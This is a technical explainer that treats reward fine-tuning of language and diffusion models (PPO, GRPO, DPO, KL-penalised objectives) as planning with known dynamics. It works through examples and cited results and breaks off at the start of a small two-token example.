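# Reward Fine-Tuning of Generative Models as Planning with Known Dynamics

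## Planning, reinforcement learning and reward fine-tuning

Reward fine-tuning further trains a pretrained generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, to produce outputs that score higher on a numerical reward. The reward may come from a second network that predicts human preferences or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Companies use reward fine-tuning to turn pretrained language models into chat assistants and to make them better at mathematics and programming. Biologists use it to make protein and RNA generators more likely to produce sequences with a desired property.

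Reward fine-tuning methods come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose sequences of actions by trial and error. Much of that field developed around problems like robot control, where nobody can write down exactly what will follow from an action. By contrast, a text generator's action is to pick a token (a word or a piece of one), which is added to the end of the text, so the result can be computed without trying the action. Computing good actions from a rule for their consequences is planning, an older discipline with its own algorithms. If reward fine-tuning is closer to planning than its reinforcement learning terms suggest, it may avoid some of the standard difficulties of reinforcement learning and be able to use some neglected tools.

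### Markov decision processes

Planning and reinforcement learning both start from the Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, a reward r(s, a) received after each action, and transition dynamics p(s′ | s, a), which give the probability of each next state s′. An episode begins in some initial state and runs for T steps, where T is called the horizon. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future.

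In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) solve a small example by hand. A shop has room for two items, and the state is its stock, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Each day the owner chooses how many items to order, up to the shop's capacity, and then customers ask for none, one or two, with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Each item ordered costs 1, and the shop also pays the square of the gap between stock and demand. The reward is minus the total cost, and the horizon is three days.

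The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the total reward to expect from that state onwards. For the best possible policy it obeys the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over next states. So the owner can work backwards from the last day. With an empty shelf on that day, ordering nothing costs 1.5 on average, ordering one item costs 1.3 and ordering two costs 3.1, which makes the value −1.3. With one item in stock, the best choice is to order nothing, at an expected cost of 0.3. Now take an empty shelf one day earlier. Ordering one item costs 1.3 that day, then leaves one item over with probability 0.1 and an empty shelf with probability 0.9. The future therefore adds 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.2, for a total of 2.5. Another step back gives 3.7 for all three days. The best policy turns out to be to order one item when the shelf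 is empty and nothing otherwise.

The advantage of an action, A(s, a), is the expected total reward after taking that action, minus the value of the state. On the last day, with an empty shelf, ordering nothing has an advantage of −0.2 relative to the best policy, and ordering two has an advantage of −1.8. Subtracting the state's value removes the effect of starting with an empty shelf, which is bad whatever the owner does, and leaves only the part of the reward that depends on the decision.

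This backward calculation is dynamic programming, the textbook case of planning, and it used the demand probabilities at every step. Gammelli and colleagues also set a reinforcement learning exercise, in which a shop owner does not know how demand behaves and must learn what each order is worth from three years of sales records.

Dynamic programming also has to visit every state, even when the dynamics are known. If n variables describe a state and each can take M values, there are Mⁿ states to visit at each step. There are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token answers from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so the backward calculation is infeasible for a language model. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) note in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* that once the model is known, finding the optimal policy is a purely computational problem and no longer a statistical one. The computation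 may still be intractable, in which case the algorithm goes back to sampling, but it does so to reduce computation and can choose where to sample.

### Four kinds of access to the dynamics

The distinction between known and unknown dynamics is too coarse for what follows. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, describe five levels of access to a decision process, from an agent that "only lives once" to a planner with a compact symbolic description of the world. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, instead classify access by the order in which an algorithm may query the dynamics and by whether a query returns one sampled next state or the probabilities of all possible next states. For generative models, four kinds of access matter.

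With the weakest form of access, the algorithm can only act in episodes. It takes an action, observes the next state, and must take its next action from there. When the episode ends, it returns to a fixed start. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume no more than this.

A simulator with resets also lets an algorithm return to a chosen intermediate state and generate from it again. (Moerland and colleagues use "resettable" more narrowly, for a return to the start only.) In the version that Mhammedi and colleagues study, the algorithm may return to any state it has already encountered. Their prime example is Go-Explore, which used resets to beat the best ordinary agents by a wide margin on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which random play almost never earns a reward. Nearly every simulator allows resets, yet most algorithms don't use them. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement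 Learning via Local Planning* (2023) calls this somewhat surprising, since researchers routinely train in simulators but treat them as though they were the real world.

With an exact model, the algorithm can compute the probability p(s′ | s, a) for any state and action, including states that no episode has reached. It can also average over next states without sampling them. This second benefit disappears if the dynamics are deterministic, because a single simulator query returns the only possible next state. The gap between a good simulator and an exact model is then fairly small.

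The fourth kind is an exact model with derivatives. The algorithm can also compute how the next state changes when the current state or action changes slightly. By chaining these derivatives from the last step back to the first, it can compute how an early action affects the final state and, if the reward is differentiable, the final reward. This requires states and actions that vary continuously.

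| System | Resets to any state | Exact transition rule | Derivatives of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | No | No | No |
| Atari game in an emulator | Yes | Not in usable form | No |
| Go | Yes | Yes | No, moves are discrete |
| Language model writing one answer | Yes | Yes | No, tokens are discrete |
| Diffusion model producing one image | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A robot is at the bottom because friction and contact between surfaces are hard to model accurately, and because nobody can return a fallen robot to the exact state it was in half a second earlier. Engineers do build robot simulators with resets, but the rule they then know exactly is the simulator's, which only approximates the robot's.

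Go has known dynamics because the rules determine the board after every move. Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero can therefore search through thousands of hypothetical continuations before playing. The rules don't determine what the opponent will do, which AlphaZero handles by playing both sides. A language model writing a single answer is simpler in this respect because it has no opponent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) sorts well-known problems by whether their dynamics are known. It groups language-model training with board games, and lists Atari, StarCraft and robotics as problems with unknown dynamics.

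### Planning in a learned model

When the dynamics are unknown, an algorithm can still plan by first learning an approximation to them, which is called model-based reinforcement learning. In the basic form described by Gammelli and colleagues, an agent acts for a while and records what happened, fits a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and then plans as if the network's predictions were correct. A variant called Dyna keeps an ordinary trial-and-error learner and also trains it on experience simulated with the learned network. Model-free methods learn a policy or a value function directly from experience, without modeling the dynamics.

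(The word "model" does double duty here. A dynamics model predicts next states. A language model, in the terms of a decision process, is the policy.)

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduces an agent of this kind, PlaNet, for simulated control tasks such as swinging up a pole using only camera images. To choose an action, PlaNet samples many candidate sequences of actions, scores each one inside the learned model, concentrates the next round of sampling around the best, and repeats. It executes the first action and then plans again. The same planner solved every task the paper considers when it was given the true dynamics, which suggests that learning the model was the hard part. The paper lists the usual problems with learned models: inaccurate predictions, errors that accumulate over many steps, an inability to represent several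 possible futures, and overconfidence away from the training data. Even a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets a hundred steps in a row right only 37% of the time.

How much errors in a learned dynamics model hurt planning depends on the domain. MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, had to learn its own dynamics model instead of being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) compared search in the learned model with search in a perfect one. In Go, the learned model did as well, even with 10 seconds of thinking per move against roughly 0.1 seconds in training. On Atari games, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move, "perhaps because of greater model inaccuracy". A learned model can therefore be as good as a known one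 for practical purposes, at least in a domain as regular as Go, but its users have to test whether it is.

Known dynamics need no such test because appending a token involves no prediction error at any step, even in text unlike anything in the training data. An optimiser therefore has no errors in the dynamics to exploit, whereas *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this problem is close to unavoidable for learned models.

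Moerland and colleagues reserve "planning" for methods that use a model and keep only a temporary solution for the current situation, and "reinforcement learning" for methods that store a solution for all states. AlphaZero does both, so they class it as model-based reinforcement learning. By their definitions, fine-tuning that made real use of its known dynamics would also be model-based reinforcement learning, because its result is stored in a network's weights. The looser sense of planning, computing good actions from a model of the dynamics, is more useful here because it applies regardless of where the solution is stored.

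### What reward fine-tuning optimises

A language model produces text one token at a time. Given a prompt, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats with the longer text until it draws an end token or reaches a length limit. Sun and van der Schaar describe this as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The transition is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. For example, taking the action "is" in the state "The color of the sky" always leads to "The color of the sky is".

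A diffusion model updates the whole image at every step. Sampling starts from an array of random noise, x_T. At each step the network computes a slightly cleaner version of the current array, and the sampler adds a little fresh noise of a preset size to get the next one. After T steps, x₀ is the finished image. The network was trained on real images with added noise. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao et al., 2024) treats each denoising step as a decision. The state is the current array and the step number, and the action is the choice of the next array. Flow models are similar, but their network outputs a velocity, and the sampler moves the array a short distance along it. In the standard version, only the starting noise is random.

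Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model of one of these kinds. A frozen copy serves as the reference model, π_ref. The reward usually scores a finished output y for a prompt x, so the intermediate steps receive no reward.

Rewards for text come mainly from two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The standard formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, so if A scores one point higher than B, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with the early form of this method, developers trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts and then fine-tuned on 31,000. The other source is an automatic checker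 that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs a program against tests. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, became the main way to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. Image models use similar sources of reward, such as networks that predict how attractive people will find a picture.

If training maximised reward alone, the model could drift a long way from the fluent and varied outputs it started with. The usual remedy is a penalty on that drift. For each prompt, training maximises

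E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

where the expectation runs over outputs y of the tuned model π. The KL divergence is the average, over those same outputs, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the tuned model favours outputs that the reference model considers unlikely. Suppose the tuned model always gives one particular answer, to which the reference model assigns a probability of 1%. The divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46, so the switch pays only if that answer beats the reference model's average reward by more than 0.46. A larger β keeps the model closer to home. This objective has an exact optimum, the tilted distribution, which reweights the reference model's outputs by exp(reward/β).

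In a language model, an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so trainers can also apply the penalty token by token. Practice is less settled when automatic checkers provide the reward, and some developers then set β to zero.

### Policy gradients, PPO and GRPO

Most reward fine-tuning of language models uses policy gradients. Write θ for the weights of the policy and R for the total reward of an episode. Under the policy, the probability of an episode is a product of the action probabilities π_θ(a_t | s_t) and the transition probabilities p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). The gradient of the expected reward equals the expectation of R times the gradient of the log of that product. Taking the log turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms do not contain θ, so their gradient is zero. What remains is

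∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

A score-function gradient method generates outputs, scores them, and raises the probability of the actions in each output in proportion to its score. It needs only sampled rewards and log-probabilities, not a derivative of the reward. Gammelli and colleagues derive the formula for unknown dynamics. It is also valid when the dynamics are known, but it does not use that knowledge.

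It is also noisy, because one score for a thousand-token answer gives little indication of which tokens contributed to it, and if all rewards are positive, the update pushes up the probability of even bad answers. Replacing R with an estimate of the advantage leaves the average direction unchanged, provided the estimate is accurate, and can greatly reduce the noise. The two most widely used algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

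Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict the value of every partial output, and uses those predictions to compute an advantage for each token. It also limits how far the policy can move on one batch of samples. For each token it tracks the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further that way no longer increases the objective. A drawback of PPO is the need to train the second network, which is often as large as the policy.

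Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value network. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and incorrect ones 0, the correct answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If all eight answers succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal from the reward. Wolfe notes in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* that developers usually pair GRPO with verifiable rewards and PPO with human feedback, though either algorithm can use either kind of reward.

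In their standard form, both algorithms start every answer from the prompt and generate it in full before scoring it. This uses only the first and weakest of the four kinds of access, although at least the first three are available.

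## What is known, and whether generation is still a sequential problem

Reward fine-tuning can look like a long series of small decisions with exactly known consequences. It can also look like a single decision about which output to produce, because the reward usually depends only on the finished output. Some researchers conclude from the second description that reward fine-tuning hardly counts as reinforcement learning.

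### The token-level process

For text, Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define the state and action at step t as

s_t = (x, y₀, …, y_{t−1}) and a_t = y_t

where x is the prompt and y₀, y₁, … are the tokens of the answer. The reward R(x, y) arrives only with the end token, so maximising the expected total over the steps is the same problem as maximising the expected score of a whole answer.

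All the randomness comes from the policy and each transition has probability 1, so the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. For the shop, the product would also need a demand probability for every day. The theoretical version of the algorithm in *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) estimates a reward for each token from human comparisons, then uses the known transitions to compute the exact optimal policy for that reward. The algorithm's guarantee covers the amount of data this requires, but not the computation.

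In practice, the policy is known less exactly than the transitions. Large training systems generate answers with one piece of software and compute gradients with another. Appending a token gives the same text in both, but Han and Hu note that the two can give different probabilities for the same token even with identical weights. These differences multiply over a long answer. If one system made every token 0.1% more probable than the other did, its probability for a 10,000-token answer would be about 22,000 times higher.

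### The denoising process

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, set up the corresponding process for images. They call the resulting family of algorithms denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). With a prompt c and a current array x_t,

s_t = (c, t, x_t), a_t = x_{t−1}, and the next state is (c, t − 1, x_{t−1}).

The transition only copies the action into the next state, so Uehara and colleagues describe it as an identity map.

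This choice of action puts the sampler's fresh noise inside the policy. The policy draws x_{t−1} from a normal distribution whose mean μ comes from the network and whose standard deviation σ_t is a preset number. The log-probability of a step is therefore

log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ(x_t, t, c)‖² / 2σ_t² + constant

and a score-function gradient needs nothing more. One could instead call the network's output the action and let the transition add the noise. The transitions would then be random but still known, since σ_t is fixed in advance. A standard flow model draws no noise after the start, which leaves its steps without a usable log-probability. Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow models, gets around this by switching to a sampler that adds noise at every step.

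A partial text contains every token chosen so far, while x_t carries no record of the noisier arrays that came before it. The probability of a finished image is also harder to compute than that of a finished answer, which is just the product of its token probabilities. The image's probability is an integral over all the denoising paths that could have produced it, which *VGGRPO* (2026) calls intractable, although each individual step has an exact log-probability.

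### The reward and the value of unfinished outputs

Trainers can know the dynamics without knowing the reward. Uehara and colleagues note that the reward is often unknown and that trainers must then estimate it from examples with measured scores, such as RNA sequences tested in a laboratory. Trainers must also estimate the reward when it depends on human preferences. With an automatic checker, trainers can compute the reward of any answer they have, but they don't know beforehand which answers will pass.

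The value of an unfinished output is unknown in nearly every case of interest. For a half-written proof that will score 0 or 1, the value is the probability that the model will finish the proof correctly. The probability and score of any one completion can be computed, but the exact value is a sum over all possible completions, which are too many to enumerate. Sampling completions gives an estimate, but detecting small differences in value can take many samples. Distinguishing two next tokens that lead to success 50% and 51% of the time takes roughly 20,000 completions from each. GRPO's group average is an estimate of this kind, but only of the value at the prompt, before any of the answer is written.

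In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted the predictions of PPO's value network along correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The predictions for the two groups differed only near the end, which the paper attributes to the network picking up cues in the last part of the text. But a flat prediction may be accurate, because the outcome may be undecided until late in a solution. Sampling completions from the middle of the solutions would help determine whether the predictions there are wrong.

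### The contextual-bandit argument

A contextual bandit is a one-step decision problem. The learner sees a context, picks an option (called an arm), receives a reward, and starts again with a new context. In text generation, the prompt is the context and each possible answer is an arm. The ICLR blog post *RLHF without RL* contains an early version of the argument that RLHF is at best a contextual bandit problem.

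The reduction to a single choice of a whole answer depends on deterministic transitions. In the shop example, with an empty shelf and two days to go, an owner who checks the shelf before each order has an expected cost of 2.5. If the owner must commit to both orders on the first morning, the lowest expected cost is 2.68, because the second order can't be adjusted when an item is left over. In text generation, the text so far and the chosen token fully determine the next state, so choosing the whole answer at once loses nothing.

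For text, the equivalence still holds with a KL penalty. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) shows that the expected sum of the token-level divergences equals the divergence between whole answers if both use the same distribution over finished answers, including the probability of stopping. For images, the sum over denoising steps equals the divergence between whole denoising paths, which can be larger than the divergence between the finished images.

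Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Its original derivation treats each answer as a single bandit arm. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same training objective from the token-level process, so DPO can solve the problem under either description. At the optimum, β times the log of the ratio between a token's tuned and reference probabilities equals the token's reward plus the resulting change in value. Training on comparisons of whole answers therefore yields a score for every token.

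### *RL in Name Only?*

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, draw a stronger conclusion from the bandit description. They argue that the usual way of setting up reward fine-tuning makes GRPO equivalent to a form of supervised learning. Their argument has three premises, the last two of which they present as one assumption:

1. The state is a list of past actions, and each transition appends one more.
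2. A checker gives a single reward, at the end.
3. The algorithm spreads that reward evenly over all the tokens.

The first premise holds for text but not for diffusion. Even for text, the two premises together don't make a problem one-step in any interesting sense. A maze with a known layout and a reward at the exit satisfies both if the state is the list of moves so far. Solving it can be described as a single choice among paths, but a sensible solver still works through it junction by junction. The second premise also depends on the task, because some reward models score individual steps of a solution.

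The third premise does most of the work in the derivation. Samineni and colleagues start from the GRPO objective and remove the KL penalty, citing work that found it had little effect. Next they assume that the ratio of new to old token probabilities stays inside the clipping band, so that clipping never acts. Since every token in an answer has the same advantage, they can move it outside the sum over tokens. When the ratios equal 1, as they do just after sampling, the gradient for a group of G answers is

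(1/G) Σ_i (A_i / |y_i|) Σ_t ∇ log π(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t})

where A_i is the advantage of answer i and |y_i| its length. This raises the log-probability of correct answers and lowers that of incorrect ones. Filtered supervised fine-tuning does the first half: the model writes answers, a checker sorts them, the model trains on the correct ones, and the cycle repeats. Samineni and colleagues add the incorrect answers with a negative sign.

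They compared these methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and on Countdown, where the model must reach a target number by combining three or four given numbers with arithmetic. The table gives the percentage of test problems that two small Qwen models solved.

| Model and task | GRPO | Correct answers only | Incorrect answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 51.7 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
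| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 44.0 | 0.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 53.6 | 0.0 | 65.9 |

On GSM8K, the two-sided method and GRPO score about the same, even with larger models: 83.7 against 82.4 for DeepSeek-Math-7B, and 91.5 against 92.1 for Qwen3-8B. But on Countdown, the larger Qwen model scored 5.5 points higher with GRPO, a gap that chance in drawing 1,000 test problems would seldom produce. The gap was larger in a transfer test, where a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on GSM8K and tested on the harder MATH-500 problems. It started at 40.8 and scored 34.0 after GRPO and 49.4 after two-sided fine-tuning. Two equivalent methods should not differ by 15 points unless the results vary a lot from run to run.

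### What the reduction leaves out

Despite its name, the supervised method in these experiments differs from ordinary supervised fine-tuning in several ways. Samineni and colleagues restored clipping and the probability ratios for the actual training runs, and they discard groups in which all answers are correct or all are incorrect. Their method also trains on negative examples, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not. Without negative examples, the larger Qwen model scored 18 points lower on Countdown than it did with GRPO, although the smaller one scored higher.

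The weights differ as well. If two of eight answers are correct, GRPO gives the correct and incorrect answers equal and opposite total weights, since 2 × 1.73 and 6 × 0.58 are both about 3.5. The two-sided method gives every answer a weight of magnitude 0.5, so the incorrect answers together count three times as much as the correct ones. The similar GSM8K scores therefore suggest that the exact weights matter little on that task, but they don't show that the algorithms are equivalent.

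A more basic problem is that the reduction is not specific to language models. None of its steps uses the known dynamics, because the transition probabilities drop out of the score-function gradient in every decision process. If engineers gave a robot one score per episode and credited all its movements equally, training it would also be weighted supervised learning on its own episodes.

Giving every token equal credit is a choice of algorithm. PPO assigns a different advantage to each token with exactly the same transitions and final reward, and other methods replace even credit by sampling from intermediate states. Even credit also doesn't assume that all tokens matter equally. Han and Hu show that, before clipping, giving every token the final reward yields an unbiased estimate of the same gradient as giving each token its own advantage. The drawback is that the estimate is noisier. Suppose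 an answer can open with "So" or "Thus", and the choice has no effect on success. In a single correct answer, the opening word gets as much credit as the decisive step, but over many answers each opening is followed by success equally often, so the updates from the opening word cancel out.

Some effects come from the algorithm, such as the growth in answer length that Samineni and colleagues analyze. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length. An incorrect answer with an advantage of −0.58 receives a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 if it has 1,000, which encourages long incorrect answers. In their Countdown runs, incorrect answers grew much longer under GRPO and under the two-sided method, but not when training used only correct answers. They conclude that longer answers are not evidence of better reasoning. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the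 division by length, which requires no change to the transitions.

### When the one-step description works better

Wang and colleagues deliberately treat generation as a single decision. Their algorithm, SPPO, keeps PPO's clipping but trains its value network to predict only the chance of solving the prompt. Every token in an answer then gets the same advantage, which is the reward minus that prediction. Across five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 45.0% before training, 48.1% with SPPO, 47.1% with GRPO and 44.1% with standard PPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.5% before training, 58.1% with SPPO, 57.4% with GRPO and 56.4% with standard PPO. SPPO also reached GRPO's peak performance 5.9 times faster, because it needs one answer per prompt instead of eight.

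One value per prompt may be easier to learn than thousands of values per answer. In Samineni and colleagues' GSM8K runs, where answers had at most 1,024 tokens, PPO finished within half a point of GRPO. Wang and colleagues trained their value network on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, so PPO may struggle mostly with long answers. SPPO is also less of a one-step method than its description suggests, because it still computes and clips a probability ratio for every token.

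The evidence on whether to treat image generation as a multi-step problem has shifted. Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which generates images and retrains on them with the ordinary diffusion loss, weighted by reward. Reward-weighted regression treats generation as a single decision and has to approximate the probability of a whole image, which is intractable. DDPO did better, which seemed to favour the multi-step description. Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, have since dropped the step probabilities that DDPO uses. They prove that, up to errors from using finite steps, DDPO trains the network towards the same target as pretraining but with noisier examples, because it pairs each noisy array with a neighbouring noisy array instead of the clean image. Their method adds fresh noise to finished images and applies the pretraining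 loss, weighted by advantage.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this method scored 0.98 on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, while Flow-GRPO scored 0.95. It also trained about 16 times faster. With a reward that predicts human preferences, it needed about a thirty-fifth of the compute for a comparable result. Unlike reward-weighted regression, it allows negative advantages, so training can push the model away from bad images as well as towards good ones. DDPO's earlier success may have come more from negative advantages than from treating denoising as many decisions.

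### Data and computation

An algorithm that always starts from the prompt and sees one score at the end gets the same information under either description, but the bandit description doesn't help it find a good arm. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (2025) shows formally that each sequence is a separate arm unless we make assumptions linking the rewards of different sequences. Without them, the reward lost over T rounds, relative to always choosing the best of K arms, grows at least in proportion to √(KT) in the worst case. For a 100-token answer, K = 10⁵⁰⁰, so learning by trying arms is hopeless. Practical algorithms avoid this because the network generalises across answers and builds each one from token probabilities.

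Zhong and colleagues offer a calculation in favour of the sequential description. Suppose an answer has H tokens, each chosen from A possibilities, and the best answer has a probability of at least A^(−ξ) under a strong model whose log-probabilities serve as the reward. With one score per answer, finding the best answer can take A^H attempts. With a score for every token, A^(ξ+1) attempts are enough when ξ is small, because a low-scoring opening rules out every answer that starts with it. For A = 10, H = 20 and ξ = 2, that is 1,000 attempts instead of 10²⁰. But a score for every token contains more information than a single total, so the result does not show that the sequential description needs less data when the only reward comes at the end.

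When the dynamics and reward are both known, the advantage of treating generation as a sequential problem is computational. For example, if the reward is a proof checker whose code the trainer has, the trainer has nothing left to learn about the dynamics or the reward, but finding a proof can still be very hard. The sequential description allows an algorithm to keep a promising half-finished proof and try several endings. Writing ten separate answers of 1,000 tokens requires generating 10,000 tokens, while writing ten endings to a shared first half requires 5,500. A bandit formulation treats each complete answer as a single action, so it cannot represent this saving. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) treats data and computation as separate requirements for this reason.

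The same distinction applies to another argument in ICLR Blogposts, that RLHF brings in no new information because the model generates the samples itself and a fixed reward model scores them. This is correct, and it is also true of a chess program that searches from a known position. The program learns nothing about the rules by searching, but it finds better moves. Planning uses information that is already available to choose good actions, so the argument is a reason to call RLHF planning rather than trial-and-error learning.

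*SeeUPO* (2026) applies the bandit description only to single-turn tasks, because in a conversation or a task with tools, the user or a tool determines part of the next state.

### The pretrained model as a model of language

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a rival description, in which the pretrained model is a learned dynamics model. Pretraining taught it to predict how text continues, much as a robot's dynamics model predicts how a movement continues. On this view, reward fine-tuning optimises a policy on top of that model, so most current fine-tuning would be a form of model-based reinforcement learning.

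The pretrained model can serve as the known dynamics only if the policy is defined separately from it. One way to do this is to let the pretrained model, frozen as a reference, generate the text by default. The policy's action is then a shift in the next-token probabilities, and the KL term penalizes this shift.

| Description | State | Action | Environment | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level process | Prompt and text so far | Next token | The rule that appends the token | The model in training |
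| Contextual bandit | Prompt | Whole answer | The reward | The model in training |
| Pretrained model as dynamics | Prompt and text so far | Shift in the next-token probabilities | The reference model | The shifts that training adds |

In the third description the transitions are random, since the environment now draws the tokens. They are also learned, but in ordinary fine-tuning this does not introduce the errors that trouble planning in a learned model. A robot's dynamics model, for example, approximates a physical world that may behave differently when the plan is carried out. The reference model's probabilities, by contrast, are the exact quantities in the KL penalty, and a trainer can compute them for any text. A poor match between these probabilities and human writing makes the starting point worse but introduces no error into the optimisation.

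The match between predicted text and the real process matters when a model predicts something outside itself, such as a user's next message or the output of a program that nobody has run. A policy that scores well against the prediction may do badly with the real user or program. For a single answer, the token-level process avoids this problem and separates the exact rule for appending tokens from the learned behavior of the network that chooses them.

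## The exact optimum under a KL penalty

When the dynamics are known and the reward is fixed, the KL-penalised objective is fully specified. A one-line formula gives its maximum, but only if the policy controls all the randomness in the process. The formula has a long history in control theory.

### The tilted distribution

For a prompt x, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the outputs y of the tuned model π. Define

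π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's outputs. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logs gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). If we put this expression in place of the reward, π_ref cancels and the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π*(· | x) )

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, the tilted distribution, and the maximum value is β log Z(x).

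The tilted distribution multiplies the reference model's odds between two outputs by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies the odds by about 22,000. An output that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the distribution, because Z(x) cancels it.

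Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 to correct answers and 0 to incorrect ones, and β = 0.1. If the reference model is right 1% of the time, the tilted distribution is right 99.6% of the time. If the reference model is right one time in a million, the tilted distribution is right only 2.2% of the time. Correct answers keep their relative probabilities, so the optimum favours clear proofs over clumsy ones only as much as the reference model does. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the reference model's own distribution over correct answers.

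### The soft value

The formula gives probabilities for whole outputs, but a language model generates one token at a time. We find the next-token probabilities by working backwards, as in the shop example.

Take a text s that needs only one more token. Choosing that token is a one-step version of the same problem, with the reference model's next-token probabilities in place of its output probabilities. The best achievable value is therefore β times the log of the average of exp(r/β) over the last token. This is the soft value of s, written V_β(s). One token earlier, the soft value takes the place of the reward, and the argument repeats:

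V_β(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp( V_β(s′)/β )

Here s′ is s with token a appended, and the soft value of a finished answer is its reward. The optimal policy at each step is

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( (V_β(s′) − V_β(s))/β )

Multiplying these probabilities along an answer cancels the intermediate soft values and leaves π_ref(y | x) exp( (r(x, y) − V_β(x))/β ). This is the tilted distribution again, with V_β(x) = β log Z(x).

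The recursion resembles the Bellman equation, but with a soft average instead of the maximum. When β is very small, the soft value approaches the highest reward the reference model can still reach, and when β is very large, it approaches the reference model's average reward.

Substituting the recursion into itself until the answer ends gives

V_β(s) = β log E[ exp(r/β) ]

where the expectation runs over the reference model's completions of s. The soft value measures how well the optimal policy can do from s, yet the formula needs samples only from the reference model. In the shop, by contrast, the owner had to find the best order for the last day before valuing any order on the day before.

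For diffusion, an integral over the next array replaces the sum over tokens. Uehara and colleagues show that the resulting policy produces finished images with exactly the tilted probabilities. The penalty applies to whole denoising paths, whose divergence can exceed that of the images. But the two divergences are equal at the optimum, because the reward depends only on the finished image, so the optimal policy changes how likely each image is without changing the distribution of paths that lead to it.

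### Two tokens and a coin

Suppose a model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1, and the reference model gives both values equal probability at each step. The output 11 earns a reward of 2, the other three outputs earn 0, and β = 1.

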